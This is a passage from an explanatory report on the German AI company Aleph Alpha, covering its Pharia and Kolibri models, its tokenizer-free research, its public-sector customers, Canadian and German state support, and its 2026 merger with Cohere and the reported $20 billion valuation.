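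The French company Mistral is the closest comparison. It raised €385 million in December 2023, about three and a half times the equity Aleph Alpha had raised the month before, and released several new models over the following months. Aleph Alpha made no notable updates to Luminous in that time. People close to Aleph Alpha told Bergen that slow decisions and the pressure of being a national champion had held it back. They also described arguments among its leaders over whether to launch a chatbot and whether to expand abroad, while Andrulis concentrated on German customers.

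Aleph Alpha therefore had almost no chance of building and maintaining a frontier model with the money it had. It might have built a good mid-sized model for European languages, as Mistral did, if it had worked faster and sold more widely. In August 2024 it stopped competing with OpenAI and Meta on model performance and focused its business on software for using AI models, including those of its rivals.

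## Aleph Alpha from 2024 to 2026: small models, software and new leaders

After the change of 2024, Aleph Alpha mainly sold software that its clients use to build chatbots and other AI applications, according to Hemmadi. In September 2024, Andrulis told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough for a business and did not justify the investment. The poor sales of Luminous supported his view. By then, customers could also download capable models from Meta and Mistral for free, but many still needed help connecting a model to their files, controlling who used it and checking its answers.

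Aleph Alpha kept training models, but much smaller ones. Together with the software, it released two 7-billion-parameter models, each a tenth the size of Luminous-supreme. According to The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha unveils new AI stack Pharia AI*, chief research officer Yasser Jadidi considered efficiency and specialisation more important than size. The company did not rule out larger models.

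### PhariaAI

Aleph Alpha presented PhariaAI as an operating system for generative AI and advertised its hybrid execution, explainability and auditability. With hybrid execution, the building authority in the earlier example could run some parts of the system on its own computers and others in a cloud. Explainability would let an official see which paragraph of the building rules had influenced an answer, and auditability would let a supervisor check later how the system had reached it. According to the online company profile *Aleph Alpha*, customers can use PhariaAI as a service on STACKIT or install it on their own premises.

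The two models, both named Pharia-1, covered seven languages and gave short answers. Aleph Alpha rated them as equal to the latest open models of similar size. At 16 bits per parameter, each model's weights take up 14 gigabytes, so a single modest graphics processor can run it. The first model had no extra safety training, and Aleph Alpha recommended it for critical applications because it would not refuse tasks. The second had additional guardrails.

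Anyone could download the weights, but the licence allowed only non-commercial research and education. Aleph Alpha said it had also published the complete training code. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found a reasonably well documented code library but nothing that showed how the company had used it to train Pharia-1. Dingemanse (2025), writing for the same index, recalled looking for the older Luminous model without finding it. Paying customers may not mind these gaps, since they get a working copy. But Aleph Alpha also advertised that it had trained Pharia-1 in line with European law, and outsiders would need more information to check that.

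### Why tokenizers handle German badly

Aleph Alpha's main research topic in these years was how a model takes in text. A language model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and replaces each piece with its number.

The most common way to make this list is byte pair encoding. The program starts with single characters and finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text. It adds that pair to the list as a new token, then counts again, until the list has perhaps 64,000 entries. In English, "t" and "h" merge early, "th" and "e" soon after, and common words mostly end up as one token, while rare words remain split into several.

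German has a great many rare words because writers can join nouns without a space. A tax office sends out a *Grundsteuerbescheid*, a property tax assessment, made up of *Grund* (land), *Steuer* (tax) and *Bescheid* (official notice). A tokenizer built from English text might cut it like this:

Gr · unds · te · uer · bes · che · id

Tokenizers split words differently, but seven tokens for one word is realistic. The piece "unds" joins the end of *Grund* to the first letter of *Steuer*, so the model has to work out the word's meaning from fragments that have no meaning of their own. The model also does a full round of computing for each token, so more tokens raise the cost of running it.

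In *T-FREE*, Deiseroth, Brack and colleagues (2024) counted how many tokens different tokenizers need per word of Wikipedia text. The last row of the table shows the method they developed at Aleph Alpha and several German research institutes.

| Tokenizer | English | German | Russian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from English text, 64,000 tokens | 1.28 | 2.00 | 11.43 | 9.46 |
| Mistral, 32,000 tokens | 1.40 | 1.93 | 2.56 | 4.72 |
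| Cohere's Command R, 255,000 tokens | 1.15 | 1.41 | 1.59 | 1.58 |
| T-FREE | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.34 | 1.09 |

Cohere's tokenizer does well because of its large vocabulary, but that vocabulary takes up space in the model. Each token needs a row of numbers in two tables, one for reading and one for writing, and Deiseroth and colleagues put the two tables in Command R at 6.3 billion parameters. Some of this space is wasted, because between 15% and 35% of the tokens in the vocabularies they examined were near-duplicates, such as the same word with and without a capital letter.

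### T-FREE: describing a word by its letters

T-FREE splits text into words and describes each word by all its groups of three neighbouring characters, including the space at either end, instead of using a fixed list of tokens. With an underscore for the space, *Steuer* becomes `_St`, `Ste`, `teu`, `eue`, `uer` and `er_`. The plural *Steuern* shares the first five of these, so the two words have similar descriptions and the model doesn't have to learn each form separately.

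A hash function is a fixed rule that turns a piece of text into a number that looks random. T-FREE uses several of them to assign each group of letters to rows in a table, and the word's vector is the sum of those rows:

e(w) = Σ E[hⱼ(t) mod v], summed over every group t in the word w and j = 1, …, m

Here E is the table, v is its number of rows and h₁ to hₘ are the hash functions. With 8,000 rows and ten hash functions, the six groups in *Steuer* select 60 rows. Two groups may share a row, but two words are very unlikely to select the same set, so a small table can represent a huge number of words.

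To write, the model estimates for each row whether the next word uses it. The software then compares these estimates with the pattern of every word in a dictionary and picks the best match.

The tables are 87.5% smaller than those for 64,000 tokens. In tests with small models, a T-FREE model with 0.84 billion parameters did better on average across 18 English benchmarks than a conventional one with 1.07 billion. The researchers also trained two larger models, first on English and then on German. The T-FREE model's German scores rose by about 5% and almost reached its English level, while the conventional model's barely improved.

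The best-known figure from this work is that T-FREE uses 56% fewer units of text than Mistral's tokenizer. That is an average over five languages, and Arabic and Vietnamese account for much of it. For German alone, the reduction is 39% compared with Mistral's tokenizer and only 16% compared with Cohere's, as the table above shows.

Long compounds also expose two weaknesses. The software can add words from the user's prompt to the dictionary, but the model has to assemble a compound from parts if it is in neither. The researchers also expected numerical problems with very long words, because the sum has so many terms. They considered this unimportant, since words of more than ten letters make up less than 2% of their English data. That is less reassuring for German, where a compound such as *Grundsteuerbescheid* has 19 letters.

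### The hierarchical model: spelling words out

*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that works without the dictionary. A small encoder reads one word at a time as bytes, the units in which computers store text (usually one per letter), and condenses it into a vector. A much larger network, the backbone, uses the sequence of word vectors to compute a vector for the next word. A small decoder then spells out that word byte by byte until it produces an end-of-word mark, and the encoder reads the new word in turn. The model can therefore write a compound word that never appeared in its training data.

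The large backbone runs once per word instead of once per token, which saves computing. In simplified form, the costs of processing a text are:

conventional model: T × (P + H)

hierarchical model: W × P′ + 2 × (B + W) × c

T, W and B are the numbers of tokens, words and bytes in the text. P and P′ are the numbers of parameters in the two backbones, H is the number in the conventional model's token tables, and c is the number in either the encoder or the decoder, which are the same size. In the largest experiment, P′ was 9.2 billion and c was 55 million, so reading and spelling the letters of an English word of average length added about 8% to the backbone's computation.

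The saving depends on the language. A tokenizer built from English text split 1,000 words of the English training data into about 1,450 tokens, and 1,000 words of the German data into about 2,700. The hierarchical model processes 1,000 words in both cases.

Neitemeier and colleagues trained both designs on the same English text with the same amount of computing, and the results were similar on most tests. At the largest size, the hierarchical model scored 32.0% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the conventional model scored 32.6%. Guessing gives 25%, so neither had learned much of that material. The hierarchical model was better at predicting the last word of a passage, scoring 73.8% against 67.9% on one version of the test. Typing errors also affected it less, and when the questions were put in capital letters, the conventional model's accuracy fell three times as far.

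When training continued in German, the hierarchical model processed the text 1.9 times as fast as a model whose tokenizer had been trained only on English. It also scored higher in German and kept more of its English ability. A company adapting a foreign model to German may well start with such a tokenizer, but one that builds a model for German from the start can choose a better one.

The hierarchical design also needs more memory for its weights, which is a drawback for customers who run the model privately. For the same amount of computing, it has 9.2 billion parameters in the backbone alone, against 7.0 billion for the conventional model. It needs less memory for the text being processed, which partly offsets this. Splitting at spaces also doesn't suit Chinese or program code, and Aleph Alpha later switched to the Unicode standard's definition of a word.

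In Davos in January 2025, Aleph Alpha announced a tokenizer-free architecture as a way to teach models new languages and industry knowledge (Aleph Alpha, 2025). It also converted Meta's Llama 3.1 into *llama-3_1-8b-tfree-hat-sft*, which has an encoder and a decoder in place of the tokenizer. This let the company build on a backbone that Meta had already paid to train, but the licence again excluded commercial use.

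### Faster answers and better-supported ones

Two smaller projects dealt with problems that customers have once a model is running. Alpha-MoE, a software library from 2025, speeds up mixture-of-experts models that run on several graphics processors at once. Each layer of such a model normally runs as a series of small programs, and the processor loses time storing and reloading results between them. Alpha-MoE combines these programs into one large one. Deutscher reports that the library can double the speed at which a model produces text.

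The other project deals with hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation, which are answers that sound plausible but have no basis in the documents. It borrows the Merlin-Arthur protocol from theoretical computer science, in which a powerful but untrustworthy Merlin offers evidence and Arthur has to check it. In machine-learning versions, one program gives the model helpful evidence and an opponent gives it misleading evidence, and the model should accept only the helpful evidence. Aleph Alpha's researchers used the protocol to put bounds on mutual information, which measures how much a passage reduces the uncertainty about the answer. If it is close to zero, the answer hardly depends on the passage. AtMan could show this dependence for one answer at a time, whereas a bound applies to the system's answers on average and can't guarantee that a particular answer, or the document itself,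 is right.

### New leaders and job cuts

Andrulis left soon after the company changed its business. Reto Spörri and Ilhan Scheer took over the management, probably in the second half of 2025, when the company began a strategy review. The result was public by March 2026. Aleph Alpha cut about 50 jobs, which it attributed to a review by "the new leadership team", and said it planned no further cuts. It wanted to focus on the areas with the most growth potential. The company had announced no new outside financing since November 2023, according to Hemmadi, so it had good reason to save money. Schwarz Group also gained more power over the company, heise online reported.

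Samuel Weinbach, the other founder, was still at Aleph Alpha in April 2026 and stood next to Aidan Gomez in Berlin when the two companies announced their plan to merge. According to heise's *AI Collaboration*, Gomez hoped to gain Aleph Alpha's experience with small language models and European languages, as well as access to European authorities. Gomez also promised that Aleph Alpha's workforce would grow again as part of Cohere.

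### Kolibri

On 3 October 2026, less than three weeks after signing the merger agreement, Aleph Alpha released Kolibri (German for "hummingbird"), a language model larger than any Luminous model. It has 78.1 billion parameters and works in German and English. Like Cohere's Command A+, it is a mixture of experts. Each of its 50 layers has 384 small expert networks, of which the model uses six for each token, along with one that is always active. It therefore uses only 3.46 billion parameters per token.

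| Model | Release | Parameters | Languages | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminous-supreme | August 2022 | 70 billion | 5 | Not published |
| Pharia-1 | 2024 | 7 billion | 7 | Non-commercial licence |
| Kolibri | October 2026 | 78.1 billion, 3.46 billion active | 2 | Apache 2.0 |

*Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the Apache licence covers the weights, but that Aleph Alpha keeps the rights to its training code and methods.

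The company intends Kolibri for public administration and industry, according to the dpa report *Aleph Alpha*. TestingCatalog's *Aleph Alpha releases open-weight Kolibri with 1M context* (2026) mentions regulated industries that want to run the model on their own premises. Users can choose between four levels of reasoning, from none to high, with higher levels giving more careful but slower answers. Kolibri can also call other software, so it can work as an agent.

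Kolibri's weights take up about 78 gigabytes at eight bits per parameter. Le Fil IA's *Aleph Alpha lance Kolibri, un modèle MoE anglais-allemand en poids ouverts* (2026) lists one B200 or H200 processor, or two H100s, as sufficient. An office with the minimum hardware for Command A+ could therefore also run Kolibri, which has about a seventh as many active parameters per token. As in Command A, most layers (40 of the 50 in Kolibri) use only a window of nearby tokens, which saves memory with long documents. Kolibri's window is the last 512 tokens. The model accepts up to about a million tokens at once.

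The training text came to about 24 trillion tokens, more than a fifth of them German. This was about 40 times as much text as for Luminous-supreme, but training took only about twice as much computing, by the same estimate as before, counting only the active parameters. Like Meta with LLaMA, Aleph Alpha had used its computing to train on more text.

Aleph Alpha had researched models without a tokenizer, but Kolibri uses one, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Le Fil IA reports that this tokenizer needs 11% fewer tokens for German than that of OpenAI's GPT-5 and about 2% more for English. So Aleph Alpha got part of the saving by fitting an ordinary tokenizer to German. Using an ordinary tokenizer probably also makes Kolibri easier to run with standard software than a hierarchical model would be.

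Aleph Alpha calls the model sovereign because it built Kolibri in Germany and trained it there and in Finland, with "no foreign control". Some of the inputs were foreign. The company trained Kolibri on 768 Nvidia processors. It used Google's Gemma 4 to rephrase English web text, the French Mistral-NeMo to rephrase the German text, and the Chinese Qwen3 to label data for its quality filters. Kumar adds that Aleph Alpha filtered the training data for the political bias that such models can introduce. Customers don't need these models to run Kolibri, but they influenced what it learned.

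Kumar, an IBM engineer with a friend at Aleph Alpha, reports from the company's documents that Kolibri scored higher in both languages than every model of its size in Aleph Alpha's own evaluation. For a mixture of experts, "size" can mean all the parameters or only the active ones. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) judges that the model is not the strongest open-weight reasoning model and sees its advantages in German, compliance with European law and efficiency on distributed hardware. Both assessments can be right, because a model can be very good for the amount of computing it uses and still fall well short of the best.

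With Kolibri, Aleph Alpha returned to building large general models, which it had given up in 2024, but it has not gone back to competing with the leading developers. *I play of the cello* (2026), a study of multilingual models, gives the full title of Kolibri's technical report, which places the model "on the pareto frontier". This usually means that no rival is both better and cheaper, a much more modest aim than matching OpenAI. The report has 66 named authors, so the company still had a sizeable research team after the job cuts. Kolibri's knowledge extends to 18 June 2026, almost two months after the merger announcement, so Aleph Alpha was still training its own model while it negotiated the final agreement with Cohere.

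## How Ottawa and Berlin backed the two companies before the deal

Before the two companies agreed to merge, Canada gave Cohere a large sum for computing power but bought very little from it. German public bodies supported Aleph Alpha mainly as customers.

### Canada's C$240 million for computing power

On 6 December 2024 Chrystia Freeland, then Canada's finance minister, announced up to C$240 million for Cohere. It was the first award from a C$2 billion programme to give Canadian researchers and companies more computing power. According to Department of Finance Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024), the money would help Cohere raise private capital and so encourage its partners to build a multibillion-dollar data centre in Canada.

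At the time, Cohere didn't train its models in Canada because it couldn't get enough computing power there. *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere’s $725M Canadian AI compute plan* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that the company had used American infrastructure from Google and others. Building a data centre is risky if nobody has promised to use it, so developers look for an anchor tenant, a customer that commits to a large part of the capacity in advance. The federal money helped Cohere become an anchor tenant.

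The Government of Canada (2025) finalised the award in March 2025 and put the total cost of Cohere's project at C$725 million, about three times the federal share. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, built and operates the data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Strategic Response Fund*. Cohere buys processing power there, and other companies can do the same.

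The award was a "partially conditionally repayable contribution" under an agreement that runs until April 2049, according to the official record, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models with Compute Infrastructure*. Cohere has to pay back part of the money under certain conditions, but the record gives neither the conditions nor the amount. The award did not include shares in Cohere, which Canada bought only in the funding round of October 2026. The record's full title also mentions annotators, people who label data or rate a model's answers, so some of the project's budget was probably for staff.

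Canadian data centre operators objected that public money was paying for an American rival's building. The Conservative MP Michael Cooper raised the complaint at a February 2026 hearing, recorded in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. He called the award a subsidy for a US company with "no strings attached" and asked why the government had not required a Canadian operator. One candidate was eStruxture, which had built 14 data centres. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, replied that the government had invested in Cohere and would not tell its chief executive how to run the business.

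Solomon was right about who received the money, but he didn't answer the question, because the project's main purpose was to buy computing from CoreWeave. Cooper overstated the case, since part of the money is repayable and Cohere gets computing power in return. Ottawa could have required a Canadian operator. A senior official told Hemmadi that the choice was up to Cohere and that the project was a chance to attract foreign investment. The official expected the programme to favour Canadian suppliers of computing power in future, and said the Cohere award was probably a one-off.

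Two months earlier, Solomon had told the committee that sovereign AI was about protecting Canada's most sensitive data under Canadian law. Another MP, Tony Baldinelli, then objected that CoreWeave, as an American company, was subject to the CLOUD Act. Solomon answered that "sovereignty is not solitude" and that Cohere was a Canadian company with Canadian jobs, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research's *Evidence* (2025).

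If Cohere only trains models at the site, an American order could expose its training data and weights, which would be mainly Cohere's problem. If it also answers customers' questions there, an order could expose their data too. Gomez had said the project would help with data sovereignty, particularly for companies in highly regulated industries. The objection is strongest if Cohere handles such customers' data at the site without added protection such as confidential computing.

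### The 2025 memorandum and Cohere's first federal contracts

On 19 August 2025 Solomon and the procurement minister, Joël Lightbound, signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding with Cohere. Its purpose was to explore how federal departments could use the company's technology and how Canada could get better at using and exporting AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Ottawa will look at Cohere's tools* that Ottawa made no financial commitment and that a spokesperson for Solomon mentioned only discussions about possible tests. The government therefore didn't have to buy anything from Cohere and could still buy from its competitors.

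Some federal bodies were already using Cohere's models. The Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, had a contract with Cohere but keeps the details secret. The innovation department used a Cohere model to summarise parliamentary committee meetings. After the memorandum, Cohere lobbied senior officials and advertised for sales and technical staff in Ottawa, according to The Logic.

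In the first contract that the government made public, the federal IT department paid C$339,000 for a one-year licence, starting in November 2025, to use Command A in CANChat, the government's internal chatbot. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere’s tech for its internal AI assistant*, reports that about 11,500 employees had signed up for CANChat and that the department planned to offer it to the whole public service. The model runs on government-approved computers in Canada. Employees can also choose models from Meta, Google and OpenAI, so Cohere still has to compete for users.

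A larger order followed in spring 2026, when the innovation department bought access to North for up to 1,400 of its roughly 5,900 employees. *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes the order as the first large deployment since the memorandum. Neither side told Hemmadi the price, but the official notice, CanadaBuys' *Cohere Inc. (North) for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada*, lists it as C$965,790 for one year, or about C$690 per employee if all 1,400 use it.

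The department awarded this contract without competition, citing "exclusive rights". That reason makes sense once a department has decided to buy North, since only Cohere can license it, but it doesn't show that no other product could have done the same work.

The two contracts total about C$1.3 million, roughly half a percent of the C$240 million for computing. Unless the secret intelligence contract is very large, Ottawa was not yet an important source of income for Cohere. It was more useful as a reference customer. Cohere's head of Canadian public-sector business said the innovation department's use of North would be a technical blueprint for the rest of the government.

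One-year contracts also limit the government's risk. Timothy Lethbridge, a professor of software engineering, warned in the University of Ottawa's *Canada partners with Cohere to explore AI in the public service* that committing to a specific technology can be risky when the field advances so quickly. CANChat largely avoids this problem because it offers several models, but a department that builds its own agents in North would find it harder to leave North.

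### Aleph Alpha's public customers

Aleph Alpha's best-known public project was F13, a text assistant for civil servants in its home state of Baden-Württemberg. The company helped build the prototype, and a new version went into service in July 2024. Aleph Alpha (2024) called Baden-Württemberg the first German state to offer its employees AI tools hosted in its own data centre.

Aleph Alpha, Schwarz Digits and GovTech Campus Deutschland, an organisation that connects public bodies with technology companies, then offered F13 to authorities throughout Germany. They charged €1.50 per workstation per month and wanted 500 administrations to have it by the end of 2025, according to heise online's *Federal Employment Agency plans to spend 19 million euros on AI*.

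Aleph Alpha soon left the project. According to a note it added to its 2024 announcement, the partners decided to go separate ways after the prototype. The state continued F13 as open-source software, while Aleph Alpha developed a separate product, the Pharia Government Assistant. The split had happened by August 2025, when the government of Rhineland-Palatinate, in Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (2025), described Aleph Alpha's part as developing the prototype.

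F13 did well without the company. By July 2026 the whole state administration, teachers and the police were using it, and other German authorities were sharing the cost of development, according to the state government's answer to a parliamentary question (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Verwendung von Haushaltsmitteln aus dem Einzelplan 0201 Staatsministerium*, 2026). The state put its own development costs at €755,000 for 2024 and €1.2 million for 2025, but did not say who received the money.

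In the same answer, the state estimates that the most common commercial product would cost about €26 per workstation per month, or €1.34 million a month for its 51,500 administrative workstations. At the consortium's price of €1.50, the three partners would have shared about €77,000 a month, or less than €1 million a year. F13 would therefore have brought Aleph Alpha little income unless many other states had bought it. The state also values F13 because it doesn't depend on a single supplier and authorities can run it themselves. Aleph Alpha had used a similar sovereignty argument to sell its products, but here the argument was a reason to choose software that the state could develop without the company.

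A larger opportunity came from the Federal Employment Agency, which in 2024 planned to spend up to €19 million on Aleph Alpha's products and services over four years. The agency expected up to 35% of its 115,000 employees to leave by 2032, many through retirement. It wanted AI to help draft decisions and check applications, while people would still make the decisions. It planned to use parts of PhariaAI for this work, which can also run other developers' open models.

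The €19 million averages €4.75 million a year, several times Aleph Alpha's total revenue in 2023. But this was a framework agreement, which normally sets terms and a maximum for later orders without guaranteeing that amount. It is unclear how much of the €19 million the agency has used.

*Cohere’s Aleph Alpha deal sets the stage* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the German military was also using Aleph Alpha's technology by April 2026. The company did not receive direct subsidies close to the size of Canada's. It declared no public grants above €10,000 for 2025 in its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026).

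### From the Digital Alliance to the announcement in Berlin

The two governments began to combine their efforts on 8 December 2025, when Solomon and Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, announced a Canada-Germany Digital Alliance during a G7 meeting in Montréal. The Government of Canada's *Joint statement by Canada’s Minister Solomon and Germany’s Minister Wildberger* (2025) lists AI, digital sovereignty, infrastructure and quantum technology among its subjects. The ministers promised a further declaration on AI, which might cover computing infrastructure, industrial AI and the development of frontier models. The statement contains no budget and doesn't mention Cohere or Aleph Alpha.

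On 14 February 2026, during the Munich Security Conference, Canadian and German ministers signed a joint declaration of intent to cooperate on AI computing, research and training. They also launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, which is meant to bring in other trusted countries and reduce their dependence on foreign technology, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). heise online's *Bridging the Atlantic* reports plans for joint investment in data centres and closer cooperation on defence and semiconductors. The declaration doesn't oblige either country to pay for any of this.

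The ministers also agreed that Germany would be the guest country at the ALL IN conference in September, where Gomez announced the signed merger agreement.

Handelsblatt reported in April that the companies had been negotiating since the beginning of the year, so the talks apparently started soon after the first alliance and before the Munich declaration. According to heise online's *A political marriage*, which summarises the Handelsblatt report, the German government actively supported a merger, and Wildberger's ministry was its main advocate. The government also wanted to become a key customer of the combined company.

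In return for its support, Berlin reportedly required that some of the development work take place in Germany and that the company use data centres under European jurisdiction that countries outside Europe could not access. Schwarz Digits could supply such data centres.

Solomon and Wildberger both attended the announcement in Berlin on 24 April. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* calls Germany's role as an anchor customer the most significant structural feature of the deal. An anchor customer is a large early buyer whose orders give a supplier steady income. If those orders are reliable for several years, the supplier can hire staff and borrow more easily, and other authorities may feel safer buying from it.

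But the reports described only an intention, with no amount or starting date. German authorities must generally put large contracts out to tender across the EU, so ministers can't simply promise them to a favoured company. Wildberger's ministry was already running a tender for an AI platform for federal, state and local government. Langkamp reports in *Telekom to Build Sovereign AI Platform for the German Federal Government* that Deutsche Telekom and SAP took first place after Google and the German IT company adesso withdrew their complaints about the process.

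STACKIT's *A milestone for digital sovereignty* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the ministry awarded work worth about €250 million on its AI platform to STACKIT and the German IT companies SVA and Codesphere. Schwarz Group benefited through STACKIT, its cloud business, but neither announcement names Aleph Alpha or Cohere as a winner. Both companies could still supply models for such a platform.

### The argument for pooling resources

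The argument for joint action by middle powers starts from their dependence on American and Chinese suppliers, which Washington or Beijing could pressure to withdraw a service. Building an alternative is expensive, and a model costs the same to train however many customers use it. A company that sells to public bodies and industry in both Canada and Germany can spread this cost over more customers than one that depends on a single country.

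Solomon told Hemmadi that the merger would give Cohere the scale to serve governments and businesses stuck choosing "either a hyperscaler or hegemon". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, most of them American. Prime Minister Mark Carney had used the same phrase in a speech in Davos, where he called for more cooperation between middle powers.

Anton Leicht, the Carnegie scholar, had named two problems for these countries besides access to computing power: finding a niche in the AI economy and getting access to the best foreign defences against AI-powered threats. Goldman wrote that Cohere and Aleph Alpha were effectively trying to solve all three.

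The merger is most likely to help in selling to customers that want to run AI on their own machines, since both companies already served them. It may also give Cohere more data centre capacity through STACKIT, although the chips still come from abroad. The April plan did little for defence against AI-powered attacks, a field in which Cohere later tried to expand by buying AISLE.

The combined company is also still far smaller than its largest rivals. The Next Web put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue at $30 billion in April 2026, about 125 times Cohere's last reported figure, and Aleph Alpha could add very little to Cohere's. The merger mainly gave Cohere staff and contacts in a larger market, which is a good commercial reason for it even without the political argument. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, told Hemmadi that the company needed engineers on the ground to adapt its systems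 to customers, and that adding Aleph Alpha's team was a much faster way to grow in the region.

Pooling also raises the question of who controls the combined company. BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany's Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* cites a source who said Cohere would stay majority Canadian-owned and keep its intellectual property in Canada. A German authority would therefore replace some of its dependence on American suppliers with dependence on a Canadian one. That is an improvement if Canada is less likely than the United States to use the dependence against Germany, and if Germany has some say in the company. Germany later sought that say through a planned one-euro stake.

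### Objections to the governments' role

The companies had their own reasons for the merger, although Berlin's reported conditions and the ministers' presence at the announcement could suggest that the governments arranged it. Aleph Alpha had announced no new outside financing since 2023, Cohere wanted to expand in Europe, and Schwarz Group wanted customers for its cloud. heise judged that the deal would probably not have happened without Schwarz Digits.

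Solomon told MPs in February, during the dispute about the data centre, that the government doesn't tell companies how to do business. In April he said the merger was proof from the private sector that the alliance between Canada and Germany was more than words. So he claimed some political credit for the deal but left the decision to the companies. The German government seems to have gone further by pressing for the merger and asking for development work in Germany. The evidence suggests that Berlin encouraged and influenced the deal, but not that it started the negotiations.

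The charge of picking a winner is stronger in Canada. Cohere's award took up about a third of the C$700 million that Ottawa had set aside for private data centre projects. The senior official justified this by saying that no other Canadian AI company was large enough to persuade a cloud company to build a new site. Solomon told MPs that only the United States, China, France and Canada had companies that developed large language models, which was wrong because Germany's Aleph Alpha had been releasing them since 2022. In Berlin he openly favoured Cohere, saying, "We take care of our champions."

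Ottawa also supported other companies. It signed a similar memorandum with Coveo, a Québec company that sells search and AI software (Government of Canada, 2025), and set aside up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing. But no other Canadian AI developer received support comparable to Cohere's from the programme at that stage.

Germany spread its support more widely. It gave its large platform contracts to other companies and was also working with France on an agreement with Mistral and SAP. But Wildberger backed the merger, and the plan for Germany to become the combined company's key customer would have favoured that company over other suppliers.

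It is harder to judge whether the governments paid for a weak product. Wildberger had suggested that the two companies were leaders in AI, but heise online doubted that either was, and Aleph Alpha's early models had disappointed some users. But most of the Canadian money went to computing power, and the contracts for Cohere's products were small. Solomon pointed out that Royal Bank of Canada and Bell were also customers, which is useful evidence of quality because private companies have less reason to buy a product for political purposes. The federal North contract is weaker evidence, since Cohere didn't have to compete for it.

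Wildberger argued that AI was "not just about powerful models" but also about sovereignty. An authority that can't send its files to an outside service may reasonably choose a weaker model it can run itself. However, this justifies buying from Cohere or Aleph Alpha only if they offer something better than the open models it could run without them. Baden-Württemberg's experience with F13 shows that some authorities can manage without such a supplier.

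## The April 2026 plan and the $20 billion valuation

At the Berlin press conference on 24 April 2026, Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced a plan to join forces. In their joint release, published by Schwarz Digits among others, they said they would pool engineers and computing power from both countries, offer their models on STACKIT and speed up work on "next-generation frontier models". Aleph Alpha's shareholders and the authorities still had to approve the plan, and the binding agreement followed only in September.

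The companies did not disclose the price, a valuation or how the shares would be divided. BNN Bloomberg's *Canadian AI firm Cohere to merge with German company Aleph Alpha* reports that Cohere would not say who would make up the new management. According to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*, neither company said whether the merged business would keep the Aleph Alpha brand. Mukherjee, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) report in *Canadian AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe* that Francois Chadwick, Cohere's finance chief, wanted to close the next funding round within a few months but declined to give details.

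The location of the headquarters was also unclear. BetaKit reported a global headquarters in Toronto and a European one in Germany, while the company profile attached to the release described Cohere as "headquartered globally in Toronto, San Francisco, and Germany". In September the companies settled on Toronto and Berlin.

### Where the figures came from

Handelsblatt reported that Cohere's shareholders would receive about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. BetaKit credits the Financial Times with the valuation of about $20 billion, while The Next Web credits Handelsblatt. Delfineo's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree $20bn transatlantic AI tie-up* (2026), a summary of the Financial Times article, says that Aleph Alpha's owners would get one Cohere share for every nine shares they held. The summary attributes this ratio to two sources familiar with the terms, but The Decoder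 attributes it to CNBC.

The official release confirmed none of these figures. Dozens of articles repeat them but add little evidence, because they rely on the same few reports. By June, AFP's *Europe risks ‘total irrelevance’ without sovereign tech* was giving the $20 billion valuation without a source.

Taken literally, the exchange ratio doesn't fit the share split. If Aleph Alpha has N shares, its owners would receive N/9 Cohere shares. For these to make up 10% of the combined company, Cohere's existing shareholders must hold nine times as many:

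9 × N/9 = N

Cohere would therefore need the same number of shares as Aleph Alpha. Aleph Alpha's group balance sheet shows subscribed capital of €57,977 at the end of 2025. Shares in a German private limited company have a face value of at least one euro, so Aleph Alpha had at most 57,977 shares. If Cohere had that many and its part of the merged company was worth $18 billion, each share would be worth about $310,000. Start-ups of Cohere's size usually have millions of shares.

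The "one for nine" is therefore probably another way of stating the 90/10 split, with Aleph Alpha's side getting one share in the combined company for every nine that Cohere's side holds. If so, it is not separate evidence.

### What a value of $20 billion implies

At a $20 billion valuation for the merged company, Aleph Alpha's owners would hold shares worth about $2 billion and Cohere's owners about $18 billion. Investors had valued Cohere at $7 billion in September 2025, so its value would have risen about 2.6-fold in seven months.

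The $20 billion valuation is about 83 times Cohere's reported annual recurring revenue of $240 million. Aleph Alpha's revenue was less than €1 million in 2023, and its accounts show €31.0 million for 2024 and €41.5 million for 2025. Adding the 2025 revenue, which is about $50 million at the exchange rate in the April release, lowers the multiple to about 69. This figure is rough because it combines booked revenue with recurring revenue. The accounts don't list Aleph Alpha's customers, and orders that its investors had promised in 2023 may explain part of the growth.

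A multiple this high depends on very fast growth. *Cohere Acquires Aleph Alpha* (Patience, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Futurum, puts Cohere's annual recurring revenue at $62 million at the end of 2024, so it almost quadrupled in 2025. If it did so again in 2026, $18 billion would be about 19 times recurring revenue at the end of that year, or more than 37 times if revenue only doubled.

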